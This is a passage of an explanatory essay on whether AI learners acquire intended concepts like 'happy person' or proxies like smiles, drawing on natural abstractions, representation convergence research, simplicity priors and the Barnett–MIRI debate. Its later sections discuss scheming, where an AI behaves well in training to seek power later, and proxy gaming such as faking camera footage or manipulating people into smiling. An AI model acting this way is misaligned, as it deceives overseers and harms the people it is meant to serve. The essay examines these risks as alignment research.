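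Armstrong hoped that the supervision could be brief. He guessed that the first 2% of the assumptions might be the hardest to supply, and that a machine could then get the rest from the large body of psychology research on which behaviours are biases. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understands human concepts, perhaps from text people have written, it might be enough to tell it that a collection of psychology papers is roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the answer was no, though it would probably come much closer than other approaches.

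## The view that the world itself supplies the concepts

The smile detector has its 48,000-bit lead on machine A, which has arithmetic and loops but no concept of a person. Some researchers doubt that a capable learner would continue to lack that concept. In their view, it would need the concept to predict much of what happens in the world, and it could then describe "happy person" in a few bits.

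The invented figures for machine A show how this might work. Suppose a learner has to predict many different things about people, such as what they will buy, when they will go home and whom they will call. It could use a separate 2,000-bit shortcut for each task. Or it could spend 49,980 bits on the library of human concepts and then only 20 bits on each task. For n tasks, the library gives the shorter total if

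49,980 + 20n < 2,000n

which is true from 26 tasks onwards. At 100 tasks, the shortcuts take almost four times as many bits as the library. The engineers' learner has only one task, so the shortcut wins.

This calculation assumes that one library helps with every task and that each shortcut helps with only one task. It also assumes that the library contains human concepts rather than another set that predicts people equally well. The argument for these assumptions is based on how the physical world is organised.

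### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the best-known version of this case, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away in space or time, so a small summary contains nearly everything that matters elsewhere. It also holds that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

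John Wentworth (2025) again uses the standard example, a gas in a box, in *The Plan*. Each collision between two molecules increases any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny uncertainty soon knows nothing useful about where individual molecules are going. The only quantities that still help with prediction are those that collisions leave unchanged, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at the same short list, because the argument hardly depends on the observer.

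Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples can't single out one meaning from every possible way of dividing up the world, so a baby must have a fairly short list of candidate meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but the list could come from their similar brains rather than from the world.

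A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 post that announced Wentworth's project, distinguished the claim that small summaries are useful from the claim that there is only one good set of them. The gas example supports both claims, but cultures and academic fields often divide up the same subject differently, which counts against the second. A learner's concepts would match ours only if something close to the second claim were true.

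### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell try to make the idea exact. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of the gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other:

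P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in any part of the gas, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one corner gives you no further information about those in another.

The theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the world into the same two observations and assign the same probabilities to them. It also assumes that each agent has a latent that mediates between the two observations. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

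The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so everything they have in common must pass through it. If each observation alone determines Alice's latent, then her latent is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it too. In the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates. Alice's latent is a function of each one alone only if it is redundant.

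Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. The two majorities can easily differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 6%. Carol's uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 1 bit before any flips, and 0.058 bits on average after she sees only the second batch.

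The approximate version of the theorem then gives a limit on how much is lost in translation:

uncertainty about the majority, given the bias ≤ 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

An agent who thinks about the coin in terms of its bias can therefore work out almost exactly what Carol means by "mostly heads".

The reverse translation fails because the majority doesn't mediate. The two batches carry about 3.9 bits about each other, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 as well, which can't be predicted from "mostly heads" alone. The bias is much closer to being natural, since it mediates exactly and either batch gives a good estimate of it. If two agents both use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

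The theorem applies only when a natural latent exists, and an exact one exists only if some quantity can be read off each observation and the observations are otherwise independent. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the program that translates between latents. Bob's latent might contain the coin's bias in a scrambled form that takes a program thousands of bits long to decode. The direct translator in the vault example could be long for the same reason, even if the predictor's state fully determined where the diamond was.

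Happiness is also a much worse candidate than temperature. A contented man may read with a straight face, so happiness is not redundant across what a camera sees. Redundancy fails in exactly the photographs that would separate "happy person" from "smiling face". Over a longer period, with access to what people say, how they sleep and whom they visit, happiness might come closer to meeting both conditions, but nobody has measured how close.

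### Do neural networks converge?

If the world supplies the concepts, learners trained separately should acquire similar ones. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and researchers can check whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other's. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images closest to the image in the vision model's representation and the ten captions closest to the caption in the language model's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more pairs these two sets had in common.

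"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few. The library calculation uses the same reasoning.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance, because wider networks look more alike even on unrelated data and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, measured how similar the networks still looked, and counted only similarity beyond that. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured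 by overall geometry. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the whole arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the global trend, so they consider the question open.

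Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a more serious problem for fine distinctions. The original test used only 1,024 images, so an image's ten nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it. In a collection of that size, one vision model and one language model shared about 13.5% of their neighbours. Among 15 million images, the overlap fell to 0.8%, which is still far above chance. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours for a picture of a car might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours counted grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

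Some of the similarity also has nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar designs scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure when their weights were random, and that training lowered the score to 0.612.

Other papers are more confident that representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "overwhelming", though it acknowledges that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if two kinds of data depict the same states of the world and training pairs up examples of the same state. A fairly small model trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images matched vision models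 better than a general language model hundreds of times its size, scoring 0.184 against 0.154. Convergence therefore depends heavily on what the learner's data describe and how it trains, as well as on its size.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis before specifying what counts as the same representation. Almost any two networks match on a small sample if the comparison allows enough adjustment, but almost none do if distances must be identical.

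Human concepts are a harder test. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models group about a thousand items with how people categorised them in classic psychology experiments. The models recovered broad categories such as birds and furniture. They were much worse at matching people's sense of which items are typical, for instance that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. The models' groupings also compressed the items more efficiently, while people kept distinctions that take extra bits to encode. Since these models learned from human writing, even the broad agreement may come from the text rather than the world.

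All these systems learn from things people made, including photographs people chose to take and captions they chose to write, so the results provide little evidence about a learner with different sensors and tasks. They do make it plausible that a capable vision model will have a concept like "person". The evidence for convergence is weakest for distinctions within that category, such as the difference between a happy person and a smiling one.

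### Trees, justice and landownership

Several critics accept that the world supplies some concepts but doubt that it supplies the ones people care about most. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 post, one argued that other learners could rediscover a human concept only if it depended mainly on the thing it refers to. That is plausible for "tree", but "justice" probably depends on human social instincts, which evolved through a long series of accidents. A critic of *The Plan* similarly expects "love" and "humor" to be less natural for AI systems than for people.

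Another reader gave two examples of concepts that follow human purposes. American law used to give landowners unlimited ownership of the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, this would have let any landowner block a flight, so the law changed what owning land meant, although the land itself had not changed. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps, even though both groups had the same sea and the same kind of brain.

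Wentworth agrees that needs affect which concepts a mind uses. People on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow. But he argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. Two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones, so a few examples are enough to show which concept someone means. If he is right, "smiling, except at funerals" and most other patched proxies are not natural abstractions, and a learner that favours natural ones would ignore them. The examples from law and navigation suggest that the gaps are less clear for concepts that serve a purpose.

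He also agrees that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it. This considerably strengthens the case for counting "happy" as natural. People move house, marry and change jobs because of what they think will make them happy, so a learner that ignored the concept would predict them badly. But those predictions depend on what people believe about happiness, so a concept that is natural for this reason may be closer to the labeller model than to happiness itself.

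### The pointers problem

People's wants refer to things in their own picture of the world. For example, someone may want her grandmother's ghost to be at peace. A learner with a better model of physics has no variable for ghosts, so nothing in its model corresponds to what she wants. This is an example of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, the problem of determining which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables a person cares about, if any do.

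Ghosts are an extreme case, but the concept "person" could also cause problems. If technology could copy or merge minds, a learner's most useful variables might no longer divide the world into separate people. The theorem about natural latents would help only if the human concept were a natural latent and the learner's variables mediated between the same observations.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a variable matching the intended concept is more likely to exist, but developers still have to find it and make the system's goal depend on it. Some people think developers could find it just by naming the concept in English. Whether this works depends on what the system learns from human text.

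### Natural proxies

A proxy can be a natural abstraction too. Smiles are easy to see, look much the same across faces and help predict what people will do next. A learner that built a library of useful concepts would probably include both "smile" and "happy person".

Suppose "happy person" and the smile detector each take 20 bits to look up. The prior odds between them are then about even, so the smile detector no longer starts far ahead. With the same 1% error rate as before, three correctly labelled photographs of contented people with straight faces raise the odds in favour of "happy person" to nearly a million to one. On machine A, reaching even odds took about 7,240 such photographs.

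The engineers' original collection contains no such photographs, so it would leave the odds even. The labeller model might be just as short, because what the engineers will say is also a useful fact about the world.

### Do people care only about what they can comprehend?

A different argument would limit the complexity of human values even if other minds formed different concepts. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a 2025 post, argues that people care only about things they could, in principle, easily influence or comprehend. By this argument, something too complicated for anyone to follow could never have become part of human values, and newer values grow out of older, simpler ones.

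The post suggests measuring comprehensibility by a few properties. A green ball is easy to follow if it moves slowly and smoothly and has few parts. By this measure, diamonds and images of diamonds are easy to comprehend, the individual atoms inside them are harder, and quantum entanglements between those atoms are hardest. A learner could start with models built from the easiest variables and gradually add harder ones. Everything people care about should appear early.

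One critic objected that people have pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry or the brain. The post's author replied that taste usually behaves simply, however complicated its causes, and that an AI doesn't need to know what makes food good to leave people's tastes alone. The critic answered that judging the foods people have tried tells us little about very different ones. This last objection limits the argument to cautious systems with narrow tasks, which is all the author claims for it.

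Another critic mentioned friendship, where part of the point is that you never fully understand the other person. The author replied that a wish can be simple even when its object is complex, just as you can want a video game's random number generator to keep working without caring which number it currently holds. But "my friend, whatever she is like inside" is a short description only for a learner that can already pick out the friend, so the reply depends on solving the pointers problem.

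The argument also does little to rule out proxies. The post describes how players cheat at video games by searching the computer's memory for a number that falls whenever they lose a life. They often find two, the real number of lives and the number shown on the screen, and both are easy to comprehend. By the green ball test, a smile is probably easier to comprehend than happiness.

The author answers that exploiting a proxy usually takes complicated actions. A robot told to pile up stones in front of cameras can do it with simple movements, but to fake the video it would have to hack the cameras. Forbidding complicated actions would therefore prevent the faking. This seems reasonable for cameras but less so when the proxy is smiles, since an AI can get people to smile just by telling them to.

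A further objection came from a critic who argued that the plan needs a single scale of comprehensibility shared by people and the AI, but anyone measuring simplicity can choose the universal machine. The critic added that the scale also depends on available technology. Pink paint seems simple because factories already make it, but an AI starting from nothing might find it easier to manipulate people into seeing pink cars than to rebuild the paint industry. The author replied that many scales would work, provided developers start with properties that people definitely find easy to understand. That may well be workable, but people, not the world, would then choose the description language.

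## The view that training on human text supplies the human vocabulary

If people have to choose the description language, they could choose one that suits people. The philosopher Alexander Pruss recommends this in *Algorithmic priors and human nature* (2026) to anyone who wants to base a prior on description length. Other writers point out that a model trained on human writing acquires much of such a language even if nobody deliberately chooses one for it.

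### A language for human communicators

Pruss starts from a version of Solomonoff's prior in which random symbols of some language replace the coin flips. The probability of a situation is the chance that a random string describes it, counting only strings that describe exactly one situation. A few symbols are enough to say that all ravens are black, while describing an irregular mixture of colours takes a long list. The prior therefore favours regularities, which makes it attractive for science.

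The difficulty is choosing the language. Ideally it would have short names for nature's real divisions, but Pruss rejects this as a requirement. Finding those divisions is one of the main purposes of inquiry, and the requirement would oblige rational people to have done much of that work before they started. Existing scientific language is good enough for routine research but fails in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called revolutionary science, where the old terms describe the new theory clumsily or not at all.

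The choice of language needs some constraint, however, because a learner whose language could describe only fairies briefly would start out almost certain that fairies exist. Pruss proposes a language "that fits well with our human nature as communicators". In an earlier post, *Epistemology, anthropocentrism and Natural Law* (2015), he had considered using an idealised human mind as the universal machine. He accepts that other species might need other priors. One species might do best to conclude from three dangerous tigers that all tigers are dangerous, while another might do best to wait until it has seen more tigers.

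Pruss gives two reasons to expect a human language to lead to the truth. One is that human nature may require people to place some trust in it. The other is that a good God who loves the truth would have given people ways of thinking that suit the world they live in. The first reason does more to explain why people trust their own thinking than why that thinking would be right, and the second has force only for people who believe in such a God. Pruss partly accepts evolution as a secular substitute. He expects it to have fitted our priors to matters that affected our ancestors' survival, but not to modern physics or metaphysics.

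An obvious objection is that human language also gives fairies and witches short descriptions. Pruss's constraint excludes a language in which only fairies have short descriptions, but in English "fairy" is as short as "raven", and the Viking farmer's language described Thor more briefly than electric charge. Enough data can correct this. Suppose a fairy explanation is 50,000 bits shorter than a physical theory, but gives even odds on every yes-or-no observation that the theory predicts with certainty. The theory gains one bit per observation, so it draws level after 50,000 observations, and the learner favours it from then on.

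The concept "happy person" is a much better case for Pruss's language than physics is. Brian Cutter, commenting on the 2015 post, imagined intelligent space worms whose feelings show in completely different ways from ours. The worms should be far less confident than we are about what a human facial expression means, and our confidence is justified. Reading other people's moods also mattered to our ancestors, so if the evolutionary reason applies to any concept, it applies to this one.

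The engineers want their program to learn what they mean by "happy", a concept they formed in human terms. A human language is the right choice for this purpose, even if it is a poor one for physics, and choosing it requires no theological assumptions.

### The cost of picking out a stored concept

A large language model can learn the human vocabulary from its training text, so nobody has to write it by hand. The model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. Suppose the text is "Marta read the letter, laughed and rang her sister. She was so". A good guess at the next word depends on Marta's mood, and so do guesses about whether she will later sing, sleep badly or accept an invitation. In the earlier example, a library of human concepts took fewer bits than separate shortcuts once there were at least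 26 tasks. Predicting human text amounts to a huge number of such tasks, so a model that does it well very probably represents both "person" and "happy".

Training on human text only requires the model to represent what people write about happiness. That will usually match the intended concept, but people sometimes write that they are happy when they aren't.

For a learner that starts with such a model, what matters is the conditional complexity of "happy person" given the model. Suppose the model stores a million features, and a program can select any of them by number. Then

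K("happy person" given the model) ≈ log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

compared with 50,000 bits on machine A. The model itself is vastly longer than either figure, but the learner already has it, so its length doesn't count.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023), gives a more general version of this calculation. Even a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, could give each one its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. Carlsmith also distinguishes the bits needed to store a concept from the bits needed to point to it. "Pleasure" may take much less storage than "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. But if "pleasure" is the 15th entry in a list and "wabi-sabi" the 125,355th, their addresses take only about 4 and 17 bits. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this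 picture, since a neural network has no numbered list and nobody knows exactly what it takes to turn a stored concept into a goal.

### Measurements on real models

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something close to this conditional complexity. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it can use the model. They use Python as their universal machine and don't count the length of any libraries a program uses. Their figures are upper limits, taken from the shortest working programs they could find. Some contained a prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or small adjustments to the model.

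On a test of school mathematics, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The researchers also tried their methods on a smaller model. The best score was 1.1% before pretraining, when the model's weights were random, and 67.6% after it. The short programs therefore depended on abilities that the model had acquired from text.

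This smaller model needed a much longer program, about five million bits, to gain the last few percentage points and reach its best score. After post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. However, the post-training data included training problems for the same test, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

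In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change. They trained a model with seven billion adjustable numbers by rewarding correct answers, but let the training change only 13 new numbers, which take up 208 bits in all. The model's score on the same kind of school problems rose from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In another series of tests in the paper, the score rose only from 88.2% to 91.8%. They also mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed smaller changes, as you would expect if they already store more of what the task requires.

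When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, they needed changes to the model 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, with nothing to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit concerns only what the trainers are rewarding.

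These results support the claim that selection takes little further training once a model is pretrained, though the researchers measured skills, not concepts like "happy person". They don't show whether selection finds the intended concept, because the trainers had the right answer to every problem, so "correct" and "what the trainers will reward" picked out the same answers.

### The rater is in the library too

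Human text is full of reviews, exam marks, arguments and apologies, so a model that predicts it also has to predict what people approve of. The model then has another stored feature, "the rater would approve of this". If a rater is labelling the engineers' photographs, this feature is the labeller model, and selecting it takes about as long a description as selecting the intended concept.

| Rule | On machine A | Given a model with a million stored features |
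|---|---|---|
| Smile detector | 2,000 bits | 20 bits |
| "Happy person" | 50,000 bits | 20 bits |
| Labeller model | 80,000 bits | 20 bits |

As with a library of natural concepts, the smile detector loses its 48,000-bit advantage over "happy person", but "happy person" also loses its 30,000-bit advantage over the labeller model. The labeller model might need two entries, one for the rater and one for approval, and so take 40 bits. The prior would then favour "happy person" by about a million to one. If 2% of the labels are predictable mistakes, the labeller model would overcome the prior after about 141 labels, compared with 212,000 on machine A.

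One participant in a later online discussion argued that as a model's picture of the world improves, it can specify every goal with a shorter description, including goals developers don't want. A short description of the intended goal therefore helps developers only if it is shorter than the descriptions of the alternatives.

Carlsmith considers a more worrying possibility, that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that it could gain power later. Since many goals could motivate this, training could settle on whichever had the shortest address. Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most about 50 of a model's trillion adjustable numbers, and considers the saving very small. Under a strict universal prior, though, a saving of 50 bits favours a goal by a million billion to one. At the 1% error rate used earlier, eight correctly labelled examples would normally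 offset this advantage, but an AI that behaved well on purpose would get those examples right too. How much the 50 bits matter therefore depends on how closely real training resembles the universal prior.

### Does understanding human values answer the older argument?

By 2023, language models could discuss ordinary moral questions sensibly, and people began to ask whether this undermined the argument from the complexity of human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) claimed that it undermined part of that argument. He addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

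Barnett's claim was about specifying human values. To build an AI that pursues them, developers might first want a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understood human values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to providing one, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and usually get a judgement about as good as an average person's. He argued that MIRI had said this would be hard, so it should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

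Some of the older texts support him. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that the program may fit its makers' intentions poorly. Barnett quotes Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's quip that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which suggests that he expected machines to understand language late.

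Other passages support MIRI. In the 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky writes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", but adds that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, not only know them. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. It gives the example that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this gives them no reason to stop using contraceptives. Yet the same passage says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible, if not impossible. MIRI therefore described two difficulties years before GPT-4, specifying what people intend and building a system that pursues it. Barnett's evidence bears only on the first.

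Yudkowsky replied under the post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He wrote that the complexity of values mattered because developers have to get all of it into the AI's goals, which is a different and harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that this rebutted a claim he hadn't made.

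MIRI's defenders expected the two tasks to differ in difficulty because training corrects an AI's false beliefs about people, which lead to bad predictions, but doesn't correct indifference to their welfare unless developers target it directly. An indifferent AI need not be any worse at predicting people, or at economics or astrophysics.

The most useful exchange in the discussion was about program length. One reader suggested that Barnett had found a very short description of human values: call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits. Another participant thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model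 could be part of the AI and use all of the AI's knowledge.

This defence answers the objection about speed and context, but the 33 bits still show what a short description leaves out. A program that queries the model for its judgement and acts on it is short, but so is one that queries the model and then does something else. Barnett's evidence shows that human values have low conditional complexity given a language model. It doesn't show that they are any less complex on a bare machine, since, as one commenter pointed out, GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome. Premise 1 of the original argument can still be true of machine A while giving little reason for concern about a system that learns from human text before it acquires its goals. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so early, and that it changed some of their models of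 AI.

### How the dispute has moved

In a May 2024 note on the wishes essay, Yudkowsky repeated his distinction between prediction and wanting. About a year after his own post, Barnett wrote that he had been careless to frame the matter around what MIRI had said, and he restated his case in terms of behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to pursue its assigned goal exactly as worded, however bad the wording. Language models usually do what their users mean. This claim is stronger than the one about specification because it concerns what the models do as well as what they can describe.

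Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts. He grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. He considers both less plausible than the explanation that its good behaviour generalises, much as a person's would. He adds that this doesn't prove that AI systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

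Good behaviour on ordinary requests is consistent with each of these explanations, just as the engineers' photographs were consistent with both happiness and smiles. One critic of MIRI asked how anybody could know that a model predicts human preferences without having them, since nobody can reliably read a model's motives. A defender of MIRI's position answered that current models do care about our preferences in a sense, but that this care has to survive much greater pressure and must not turn out to be a concern for approval. He said he would change his mind if users could not talk a model into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs or outputs.

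Writing later in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motives could be reliable enough for practical use, even in situations unlike its training. But he shares their alarm at relying on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power over them.

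## Whether formal simplicity can settle the matter

The argument that the prior favours the proxy assumes a learner like machine A, which has only arithmetic and loops. The replies about natural concepts and human text assume that a capable learner ends up more like machine B, with its library. Sceptics about formal simplicity doubt that Kolmogorov complexity can settle the dispute, because a concept's complexity depends on the choice of machine and they see no mathematical reason to choose one machine over another.

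### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1955, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. His invented word "grue" applies to green things examined before some future date, say 1 January 2100, and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first dug up in 2101.

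Goodman showed that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" needs two colours and a date. Now let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. For people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then, so their definition of "green" also needs two basic words and a date.

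We can do the same with the engineers' photographs by calling people "candid" if they smile when they are happy and don't smile when they aren't. Everyone in the original five thousand photographs is candid. We can then compare two languages that share this word.

| Basic words | Definition of "smiling" | Definition of "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "Smiling" and "candid" | Smiling | Smiling and candid, or neither |
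| "Happy" and "candid" | Happy and candid, or neither | Happy |

Whichever concept the language has a word for is the simpler one.

A good reply to Goodman is that people can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but must know the date to tell whether it is grue. Similarly, a program that starts from pixels can detect a smile more easily than a mood. But this reply depends on the learner's eyes or camera, and on what the learner can already do with the input. Sceptics agree that such facts matter, but deny that a formal definition of simplicity can replace them.

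### Changing the machine changes the weights

A result that Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem makes the objection more precise. It shows that two ways of building a universal predictor produce exactly the same set of predictors. One is to feed coin flips to a universal machine and use the probabilities of its outputs. The other is to take a weighted average of a list of hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A computable rule gives each hypothesis a starting weight above zero, and the weights total at most one.

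Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights. Some machine makes exactly the same predictions as a learner that gives half its weight to "happy person" and almost none to the smile detector, and another machine matches a learner with those weights reversed.

The theorem doesn't even require shorter programs to have more weight, because it also holds for a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times out of ten. A 20-bit program of all heads then turns up about 12% of the time, while a ten-bit program of all tails turns up once in ten billion attempts. The shorter program now has far less weight, but we can build the same set of predictors as with a fair coin.

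Solomonoff's predictor converges on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data, and people often take this as evidence in favour of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argues that the convergence comes from a different property, called dominance. For any data x and any hypothesis h with starting weight w(h),

average(x) ≥ w(h) × h(x)

where h(x) is the probability that h gives to the data, and average(x) is the probability that the weighted average gives. This is the earlier limit on the learner's loss, written in probabilities instead of bits. It is enough to prove convergence, and it requires only that w(h) is above zero. We could swap the weights of "happy person" and the smile detector, or give each of the thousand shortest programs less weight than some program a million bits long, and the proof would still work.

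Defenders of a simplicity prior can reply that any set of weights must favour simplicity to some extent. At most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so almost all very long programs must have tiny weights. But this doesn't determine which of two given hypotheses has more weight, and the engineers need to know whether the intended concept has more weight than the proxy.

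### Learners that a computer can run

Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable, so nobody can run it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any method able to learn every computable pattern must also be uncomputable.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the probability the predictor gives to a 1, then write 0 if that probability is more than a half and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above a half, so it loses at least one bit per digit for ever. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so a program that follows the same construction would predict every digit without loss.

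Every learner that can run therefore fails on some computable patterns, and its inductive bias determines which ones. Defenders of Solomonoff's predictor often call it a "gold standard" that practical methods can approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. So knowing that a system approximates the predictor doesn't tell us whether it would choose "happy person" or the smile detector. Some neural networks do favour rules that compress well, but researchers discovered this by measuring the networks.

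Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. Critics complain that different machines give different predictions and that nobody can compute these predictions. Defenders answer that the predictions almost certainly converge as data accumulate, and that we can use approximations. Neth argues that these answers don't work together, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

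Suppose that, to save time, a learner on machine A considers only programs of up to 10,000 bits. It will never consider "happy person", which takes 50,000 bits on A. Another learner has the same limit on machine B, where "happy person" takes 20 bits. Both learners then see an endless supply of correctly labelled photographs, including forced smiles and contented people with straight faces. Without the limit, a learner on A would eventually switch to "happy person". With it, the learner can only move to a better proxy, and it will keep disagreeing with the learner on B wherever that proxy is wrong.

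### When a learner chooses its own evidence

The choice of machine can do more harm if the learner also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

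"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", by Leike and Hutter, shows how to construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any plan, such as doing nothing. This prior gives most of its weight to an imaginary world that behaves normally while the agent follows the plan, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose the imaginary world has 99% of the weight and an ordinary universal prior has the remaining 1%. As long as the agent follows the plan, both predict the same observations, so experience never changes these percentages. If the agent departs from the plan, it expects a reward of at most 0.01, where the maximum is 1. It therefore sticks to any plan from which it expects more than that, even if a different plan would have earned nearly the maximum.

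For example, the agent might earn a reward for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If the plan gets only every third digit right, the agent still follows it, although guessing would get half of them right. The same construction undermines a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. By choosing the right machine, Leike and Hutter can make a policy of doing nothing score almost as high as any policy can.

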